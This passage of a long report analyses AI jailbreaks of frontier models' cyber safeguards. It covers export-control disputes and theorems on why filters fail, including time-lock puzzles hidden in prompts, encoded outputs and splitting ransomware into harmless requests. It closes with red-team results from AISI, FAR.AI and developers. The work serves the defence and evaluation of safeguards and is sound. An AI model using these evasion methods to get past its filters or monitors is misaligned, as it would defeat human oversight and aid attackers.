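Anthropic has much the same strategy, which is to keep jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive and to detect them quickly. It also wants to work with its partners to find the major ones before malicious actors do. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks.

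Moussouris considered the bypass technique in Amazon's report easy, according to Fortune (2026). An official worried about copying would find that alarming. The technique would still score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale if, as the company says, weaker models can do everything in the report. That score would depend entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic ran itself.

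The best objection is that expert attackers have been fast. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI took hours to develop a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 for single questions and days to extend it to multi-step tasks. A state intelligence service can easily pay for a few days of expert work. Attacks can also suddenly become easier when someone invents a better method. CNAS notes that as recently as January, Anthropic had reported a defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak.

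Repairs can also come too late. If a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is fixed the next day. Anthropic's scale allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating, though never lower it. One reason Anthropic gives for raising a rating is a single output serious enough to require a response by itself, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

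Supporters can reply that an attacker has to beat more than one layer. AISI's testers could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long malicious task, and a real attacker would also have to evade monitoring. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, is less optimistic. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, he thinks the developers are "fighting a losing battle and always will be", but that it is still worth fighting. The argument about layers is convincing for criminals, who tend to look for the easiest route. It is weaker for a state that has the resources to search for a jailbreak, keep it secret and use it rarely enough to avoid notice.

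### Leaving defenders their tools

Stamos, now chief product officer at Corridor, organised an open letter against the export controls. He and the first signatories published "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" on 14 June, addressing it to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and roughly 100 the next day, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. By 16 June it had nearly 150. When it had 126 signatures, SC Media found at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives among the names, including executives from Sophos, Zoom and Adobe.

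The signatories mainly argue that the jailbreak enabled only secure code review, which means finding flaws in code so they can be fixed, and that this should not count as an offensive capability. They add that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi 2.7 can do the same work. Removing Fable 5 therefore takes nothing away from attackers, they argue, but deprives defenders of a tool they need to find flaws in new code and in decades of old code before an adversary does. They conclude that the government should lift the controls. They would accept regulation if it rested on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and restricted models only as far as public safety requires.

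The claim that attackers lose nothing rests partly on their being freer than defenders to choose their tools. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A hospital's security team works with the products its employer has approved, while a criminal can switch to an open-weight model the same day. The signatories also expect China's best published models to trail the American ones by only months, and suspect that its government privately has better ones.

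Stamos admits that proofs of concept help attackers as well as defenders. But he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a complete attack by themselves.

Moussouris extends the argument from the export order to the safeguards. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that the repaired classifier interrupts coding and debugging, which are the daily work of defence. She also thinks that every American developer is under pressure to install oversensitive filters so that the government won't single it out next. She argues that the danger in software comes from its bugs, which remain when a filter stops a model from finding them.

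She bases much of this on earlier export controls. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and Moussouris spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. The Wassenaar case is the closer parallel, because its rule against attack tools also restricted defenders' routine work. Encryption is a weaker parallel because it mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that writes exploits can be used to harm other people directly.

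Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, raises the most awkward objection for the signatories. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he compares their letter with a paper from April. He says some of the same people presented this ability in April as AI-driven offence and a new baseline for attacks, and in June as a defensive code check. "Nothing about the capability changed between April and June," he writes. He suspects a commercial motive, since a large threat helps to sell training and consulting, but a motive doesn't show which description was correct.

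Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". One tension is that the signatories' case requires losing Fable 5 to hurt defenders without a jailbreak of it helping attackers much. If Fable 5 is no better than its rivals, defenders can switch to one of those and lose little. If it is much better, defenders lose a great deal, but an attacker with a jailbreak also gains a great deal.

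The signatories have a partial answer. The April warnings concerned Mythos with few restrictions, while the letter defends what Fable 5's filter let through, and a small difference in quality can still matter to a team that is allowed to use only approved tools. But the signatories also describe Mythos-class models in general as "quite good", though "not uniquely good", at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 built a working exploit ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Their claim about code review is much better supported.

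Moussouris wants developers to remove only the safeguards that most often obstruct defenders or add heavily to computing costs. She and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how wide the safety margin should be. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said Anthropic had chosen her to review Amazon's report but was not paying her.

### Deciding by who is asking

Suppose the owner of the invoice shop hires a penetration tester, someone who attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The tester asks a model for a script that downloads other customers' invoices, and a thief asks for the same script in the same words. A classifier can't distinguish the two requests, since the thief can also claim to have permission. But the model's developer can check the tester's name, employer and contract outside the conversation. When credentials can distinguish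 users whose requests are identical, the developer should use them to decide which requests to block.

Anthropic argues this for the middle of its range of cyber uses. It classes penetration testing, exploit development and moving through a network after a break-in as "high-risk dual use", because both security professionals and criminals do these things every day. Anthropic wrote in July that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

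It treats identity as decisive for only some requests. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block work on ransomware or on sabotaging power and water systems whoever asks, because attackers gain far more from that help than defenders do. Anthropic intends to let anyone debug code, analyse logs or take malware apart to see how it works. Identity matters most when a request would be very useful to both attackers and defenders and its wording reveals little about the user's intent. Lutnick applied a similar principle on 26 June when he let a list of named organisations have Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline.

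The strongest evidence against relying on identity is that access restrictions have already failed. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. Officials later suspected that a China-linked group also had access. Albergotti notes that China could try to copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Somebody who takes over an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak, so a single vetting failure can expose more than most bypasses of Fable 5 would.

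Supporters can answer that a failure of this kind is easier to contain. A developer can close a compromised account and read its records, but it can't withdraw a jailbreak that someone has posted online. These steps help only after the developer notices the intruder, and they don't undo any copying. Still, monitoring is easier when a few hundred known organisations have access than when anyone can open an account.

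A second objection is that restricting access leaves out many defenders. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June, according to SC Media. Moussouris writes in her post for Luta Security that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos and will be left behind. Anthropic responds that better controls will let it approve more people. But stricter checks reduce leaks by turning more applicants away, and loosening them to admit more people would increase leaks. In June the company could not verify its users' nationality quickly enough to comply with the order.

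### The questions in dispute

Part of this argument is about values. People who agreed on every fact could still differ over how much risk to strangers a developer may accept for the benefit of its users, and over who should make that decision. But the four positions also depend on factual claims that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Can any filter stop every harmful prompt? If one could, it would be reasonable for officials to demand an unjailbreakable model. If none can, that demand amounts to a ban on any model they consider dangerous enough.
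2. How much work does a serious jailbreak take, and how quickly can a developer find and repair it? Vassilev and Anthropic need the first number to be high and the second to be low.
3. Can a classifier tell defensive requests from offensive ones? The better it can, the fewer defenders it blocks and the less a developer has to know about its users.
4. How much do defenders lose when a safeguard blocks them? Moussouris considers the loss serious, while Anthropic regards it as a frustration worth accepting in order to release the model widely.
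5. How much does a jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do with other models? Sacks and the signatories give nearly opposite answers.
6. Can developers verify users well enough to keep attackers out without excluding most of the defenders who need help?

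## Whether any filter can stop every harmful prompt

A filter could stop every harmful request by refusing all requests, but nobody would pay for a model behind it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have published mathematical arguments that, at least under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every harmful request and still let most legitimate ones through. The assumptions differ considerably, and one of the best-known arguments proves less than its author and his employer claim.

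### A rule that a filter can enforce

A perfect filter exists for some rules. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied a deliberately trivial rule under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They divide any defence into a definition of forbidden output and a means of enforcing it. Because this definition was unambiguous, any failure in their tests had to come from enforcement.

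The researchers first trained three small language models to avoid the word. The best versions avoided it in every answer to ordinary questions. When the researchers added text that an algorithm had optimised to break the training, these models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of such attacks brought the figure back to 100%, but fresh attacks aimed at the retrained models cut it to between 0% and 8.7%. Defences that screened or reworded the prompt also failed once the attacker took them into account. The researchers succeeded by checking each finished answer for the word and rejecting any that contained it.

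These models are old, and the attackers had full access to their parameters, which users of Claude Fable 5 don't have. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between defining and enforcing is still useful. A developer can enforce a rule perfectly if a program can check every answer against it. A program can't do that for "Do not help anyone break into a computer". Even a reader with unlimited time could not tell from the script that tests the invoice shop's repair whether its user had permission. In practice a developer has to enforce an approximate definition, and Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can aim for harmful answers that fall outside it.

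### Judging what a program does

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined rules about what a text means or what a program does. They began with Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science. It holds that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

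No filter can correctly identify every harmful program. A program could run a calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, encrypt all the user's files. It would be harmful only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that could always tell whether such a program is harmful could also tell whether its calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

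This argument is weaker than it looks. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real ones, where prompts and memory are finite. They answer that checking what programs do is still hard in practice, as antivirus makers have found. The theorem also rules out only a filter that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter that blocked every program it could not show to be harmless would stop all the harmful programs along with some harmless ones, though the theorem does not determine how many. Anthropic's safety margin is a rough version of that policy.

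Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which holds for answers of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the user can decode the result. They also assume that if a text is forbidden, a coded version of it is forbidden for anyone who can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer stands for a forbidden text in some code. A filter that checks only the answer has no information about which codes the user has, so to be consistent it must forbid every answer or none.

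The theorem is valid, but it also covers cases where the model contributes little. If a code turns a remark about the weather into a working exploit, most of the exploit is in the code, and whoever holds that code hardly needs the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would have to rely on general-purpose codes. Text in these codes usually looks scrambled, so a filter could refuse it, though this would also block some people who have innocent reasons for handling encrypted data. Fable 5's classifiers also read the request, where the instructions for the code would appear. Glukhov and colleagues reply that nobody may be able to tell what a complicated set of instructions will produce without running the model.

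Their most practical argument is that a user can build a harmful program from harmless parts, without using codes or exploiting any weakness in the filter. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists of functions that can each be harmless. Backup software, for instance, also has to list and encrypt files. A user can request the functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so a filter that judges each conversation alone could be right every time and still not prevent the user from getting ransomware.

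Such an attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might explain that too. A later section covers how real attackers split up their requests. Judging single requests better cannot remove the problem, so a developer has to compare requests over time, which is one purpose of Anthropic's 30-day records. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend controlling access and monitoring users, as in ordinary computer security. They also consider limiting a model to a list of pre-approved answers, which would prevent unexpected outputs but remove most of the model's usefulness.

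### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters have to screen prompts with little computing power, so they are usually much smaller than the models they protect. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The group, which includes the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, used cryptographic methods to study how an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

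In this setting, a filter receives each prompt and must accept or reject it. The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internal workings, though its developers could try out prompts on the model while training the filter. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, so a filter that refuses everything does not qualify. The innocent prompts must be varied, like those of real users.

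The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Ron Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996. Opening it requires squaring a number *x* *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number *N*. The result is *x* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo *N*. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of *N* and can use them as a shortcut. Cryptographers generally believe that nobody else can take a shortcut, but they have not proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

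Suppose an attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits and takes time *t* to solve, where *t* is short enough for the model but too long for the filter's time limit. The attacker then writes an innocent-looking prompt, using the digits to make arbitrary choices of wording. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one because it doesn't have time to distinguish the puzzle from random digits. Since it must accept innocent prompts, it accepts this one too.

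The result is hard to apply to Fable 5 mainly because the proof relies on a specially constructed model, which looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the instructions it finds. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concedes that such behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it leaves open whether a filter could catch every harmful prompt to a particular model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it extends the result to any filter-based system.

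The authors reply that contrived flaws tend to turn up in practice. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. There is some evidence of a similar pattern with AI filters. Quanta Magazine reports that another team, inspired by this theory, exploited the difference in power between filter and model to get past the filters on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. This shows that those products had the weakness at the time, but not that the weakness is unavoidable.

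A developer could close the gap with a filter as powerful as the model, but would then pay for two large models. Ball and colleagues add that someone would have to make sure the filter was safe, and that a developer who trusted such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model.

Ball and colleagues prove that filters that check answers can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, a filter for answers is trivial to build. Exploits fall between these two cases, because a program can often test whether an exploit works but can't determine from the code whether the user has permission to run it. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that may rewrite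 a prompt before passing it on.

All these theorems concern filters that work from outside the model. The paper's practical conclusion for governments is that auditors should have access to a model's parameters. Fable 5's probe reads the model's internal activations, so the theorems don't cover it. If the model did uncover a hidden instruction while processing a prompt, the probe might detect it then, but this would need to be tested.

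### Behaviour that training makes rare

Filters exist partly because training a model to refuse does not remove what it learned before. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how far a prompt can bring unwanted behaviour back. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

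P is the probability the model assigns to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good writers would assign to it, and α is the weight of the bad writer before the user types anything. Safety training makes α very small, but a prompt changes the weights because the model continues a text in the manner of whoever probably wrote it. If the bad writer is a hundred times more likely than the good one to write the prompt, the odds of the bad writer rise a hundredfold.

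Wolf and colleagues use a number, β, to measure how easily a reader could tell the two writers apart. Each sentence typical of the bad writer multiplies the bad writer's odds by about e^β. For models in Meta's LLaMA family, they estimated β at 5 to 20 and the natural logarithm of 1/α at 18 to 30. At the lower figure for each, the bad writer starts with odds of about 1 to 66 million. Each such sentence multiplies those odds by about 148, so after four sentences they are about 7 to 1 in the bad writer's favour.

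According to the theorem, some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad writer does:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

Here ε is the remaining difference in behaviour, on a scale from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Because the formula contains the logarithm of 1/α, further training adds little to the required prompt length. Making the behaviour a million times rarer adds less than three sentences when β is 5 and less than one when β is 20. If a developer generates several answers and picks the best behaved, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Standing instructions to behave well help more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own polite refusals also count as evidence for the good writer, so the user has to write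 more text to outweigh them.

The researchers tested this on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the bad writer from a real model, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used sentences it wrote as prompts. A few sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly too, which is close to the length the theory predicted. The traits they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are much simpler than writing an exploit.

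Wolf and colleagues say in their summary that any behaviour with a finite probability is open to this attack, but their theorem requires more. The bad writer has to behave badly whatever the prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. No prompt can draw out a skill that the model never had. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while an attacker who wants an exploit needs many correct lines in a row. Wolf and colleagues say the method extends to longer passages, with different values for α and β.

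The theorem also doesn't cover separate classifiers. Its prompts work because a well-behaved writer would almost never produce them, so they should be easy to detect with a filter that reads the request. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof look harmless but work only on a model built to follow them. Neither paper proves that an ordinary model must have a harmless-looking prompt that triggers the forbidden behaviour.

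Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) studied training and filters together in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They note that common forms of safety training make harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible. They ran a range of current models behind filters with limited computing budgets and gave them hostile prompts, some about cybersecurity. As they raised the budgets, the rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter.

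This is weak evidence that filters can never bring the rate of harmful answers to zero. Dutt and colleagues used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, so a refusal could be counted as harmful if it named the attack, and no filter would eliminate those errors. Some of their filters also scored risk by keywords, which makes them much cruder than a classifier trained on jailbreaks. A better filter might also lower a rate that stopped falling over the budgets they tried. They write only that such filters "may fail" to remove all harmful output.

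### The argument from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) concludes that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. The proof, which NIST announced on 9 June 2026, draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a set of rules of this kind. He assumes only that AI systems work by computation, which would make his result the most general of those covered here.

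Vassilev's 2025 preprint of the same title sets out the proof. It uses a hypothetical checker, a program that receives a statement with a proposed proof and confirms the statement if the proof is valid. One such statement is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". For any *n*, this is true of some prompts, because only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter and each outputs at most one prompt.

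If the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt, someone could write a program that tries every prompt with every possible proof until the checker confirms one, and then prints that prompt. This program would be short, because the only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself. A million, for example, takes up just 20 binary digits. For a large enough *n*, the program would therefore be shorter than *n* bits, but it would print a prompt that no program shorter than *n* bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published the original form of this argument in 1974.

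The argument shows that the checker can't establish the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, but a filter doesn't need this length to block the prompt. The proof even takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem also holds for a filter that refuses everything, since that filter can't prove statements about program length either, yet no prompt gets past it. The same is true of the filter that rejects answers containing "purple". Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks therefore does not follow from his theorem, or from his second version, which covers prompts of limited length.

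Vassilev's advice to keep searching for jailbreaks and repairing the guardrails is well supported even without Gödel's theorem. He notes that a modern model accepts prompts as long as a shelf of books, so nobody can test them all, and that people can disguise a request in countless ways.

### What a bypass costs to find

Because real prompts have a maximum length, a developer could in principle list them all and mark each one as allowed or forbidden. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a list, but it would be too long to make. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A length limit weakens Ball and colleagues' argument even less, because that argument depends on how much computation the filter can use.

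Still, a bypass that exists may be practically impossible to find. A standard modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and an attacker who tries them all is certain to find the one that opens the message. But at a trillion keys a second, the search could take about 10^19 years, so banks rely on such ciphers.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for jailbreaks. A wrong key gives no hint about the right one, whereas an attacker can learn from a prompt that partly works. Cryptographers have also spent decades attacking the same few ciphers in public, while developers replace their classifiers every few months. Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that a damaging prompt can be short, but not that it is easy to find without a badly behaved copy of the model. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof take little computation to make, but they need a specially built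 model. No theorem here gives a minimum effort for jailbreaking an ordinary model.

Someone with a stolen encrypted file can try keys at home for years without anyone knowing. A jailbreaker is worse off in this respect, because every attempt on Fable 5 goes to Anthropic, which can investigate the account, close it and retrain the classifier. The theorems leave all of this out because they cover only a single filter and a single prompt, so testers have to measure how hard a jailbreak is in practice.

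### Which meaning of "unjailbreakable" survives

These results count against "unjailbreakable" in its literal sense, that no bypass of any kind exists. They give good reasons to expect a bypass in any model that answers a wide range of questions, though they don't prove that Fable 5 or any other particular product has one. Training leaves unwanted behaviour possible, and a filter that uses little compute can miss harmful prompts that a powerful model can interpret. A developer also couldn't prove that no bypass existed, since nobody can test every prompt and no fast outside filter is safe for every model. If officials did ask Anthropic in June for guardrails that nobody could bypass, they were asking for something that no developer knows how to guarantee for a broadly useful model.

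It is not known whether a model can be free of universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a whole range of prohibited tasks. The model Ball and colleagues constructed has one, because the puzzle can carry any instruction, but none of the theorems shows that an ordinary model must have one. A classifier might catch every such technique and still miss isolated harmful requests.

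These theorems don't determine whether a model can be unjailbreakable in the economic sense, where a bypass exists but costs more than it is worth. A developer could meet that standard even if all of them applied to its model, and could fall far short of it even if none did.

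## How hard jailbreaks have become in testing

Testers usually measure how hard a model is to jailbreak by the hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. During 2025 this time rose from minutes to hours for some models, and several large tests have ended without anyone finding one. But in the summer of 2026, testers at the UK's AISI could still get through OpenAI's newest cyber safeguards within hours.

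### Anthropic's classifiers in early 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one of the earliest large tests. Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a model protected by prototype safety classifiers. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, according to *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review).

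Anthropic estimated that total from usage logs and participants' reports of the time they spent. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Nobody got all ten answers, even when Anthropic accepted half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When it required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. One participant appeared to have won until Anthropic found an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A real attacker could have used that error just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

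Anthropic then tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on an improved version of the system. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. The prototype that had withstood the 3,000 hours of human testing refused far more. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the test, said it often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. The human testing therefore showed that a very strict system was hard to break, but left open how well people would do against the improved version.

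The safeguards did less well in a public challenge soon afterwards. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report weaknesses in companies' systems, describes it in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with Claude between 3 and 10 February 2025. To pass each of the eight levels, they had to get Claude to answer a different question about these weapons. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. By then Anthropic had developed versions of the safeguards with fewer false positives, which may have made jailbreaking easier.

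When the company published the work, Mrinank Sharma, who led it, said "we're not saying the system is bulletproof", and that making jailbreaks take enough effort would deter a lot of people.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Xander Davies leads the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, he compared two unnamed models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to break the earlier model and over seven hours to break the later one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort and says it applies to certain categories of malicious request.

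The ten-minute figure makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it was. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the figure leaves out the time someone else spent inventing that attack. Resisting known attacks is still a real improvement, since most would-be attackers can copy a technique more easily than they can invent one.

One model took the team about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Developers had concentrated their defences on a narrow set of dangers, so a model could do very well in its developer's tests on the same day that people posted toxic answers from it on social media. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours. Davies saw much less progress on models whose parameters an attacker can change directly.

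He attributes the improvement mainly to money and effort. In a competition that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan, the more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The large gains came from targeted work such as separate classifiers and additional training. If he is right, developers can't expect jailbreaks to disappear as models become more capable, and a model will be robust only in the areas where its developer has spent money and effort on safeguards.

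The AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken every model it had tried, and Davies thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers. Results over the next few months supported his view. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented the next generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which had withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

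### GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

By spring 2026 AISI was testing safeguards against cyber misuse specifically. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that take the model many turns, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration fault, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

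Claude Fable 5 held up better, since AISI's partial jailbreak never worked reliably on long tasks. Anthropic said on 12 June that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. ValueTheMarkets reported in *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* that external bug-bounty testing accounted for over 1,000 hours.

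Bounty programmes have added little evidence so far. Anthropic opened one on HackerOne after Fable 5's return, but no results appear to be public. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme for AI models, claimed during the withdrawal that it had 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5. 0DIN has a commercial interest in a high count, and the count alone doesn't show whether any of the jailbreaks would help with an attack.

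OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared not to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A developer has no commercial reason to exaggerate a result like this, so it deserves more trust than most claims in system cards.

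AISI's testers had help that outside attackers don't. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that reviews flagged conversations, and they saw each classifier's verdict as it came in. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one GPU. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, which measures how well a model reproduces known vulnerabilities. With nothing blocked, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. Like the 99% that Anthropic reports for its repaired Fable 5 classifier,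 this last result applies to one technique the company already knew about.

### No universal jailbreak in a model that AISI had broken

Later that month FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published a ranking of how well models resist known attacks. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques in 1,500 ways, 1,000 generated at random and 500 built with expert guidance. They tried every combination on each model. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, one of which was cybersecurity.

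FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200 on each, so it reports the cost of finding one in those models as "above $14,200".

The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the method also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours three months earlier. Repairs by OpenAI may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because AISI had also broken GPT-5.6 repeatedly just before its launch. FAR.AI tried a fixed set of published techniques, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones and adapt them to what they saw. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

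The ranking is strong evidence that developers know how to make models harder to break and that some had not done so. In mid-2026, anyone with a few hundred dollars and published techniques could break two leading models, while two others withstood the same attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required a technique to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. Older cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits either. In its own searches, OpenAI could use the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, and it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI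 says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

Astra's training also makes it harder to jailbreak. In a test without the classifiers, it refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because attack programs had generated the prompts to break earlier OpenAI models. But half of the prompts came from a program whose attacks OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so training on similar prompts can't fully explain its score.

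The card's section on jailbreak testing includes no tests by AISI, which had jailbroken both of OpenAI's previous flagship models. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had posts on Astra's behaviour, but none on jailbreaking Astra, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. AISI may have run such tests and left the developers to report them, as it did with GPT-5.6. For now, the evidence that Astra's safeguards are harder to break comes from OpenAI and organisations that do testing for OpenAI.

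| Model | Date | Tester | Effort | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind Anthropic's prototype classifiers | Reported early 2025 | 183 bounty participants | Over 3,000 hours in total | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No universal jailbreak |
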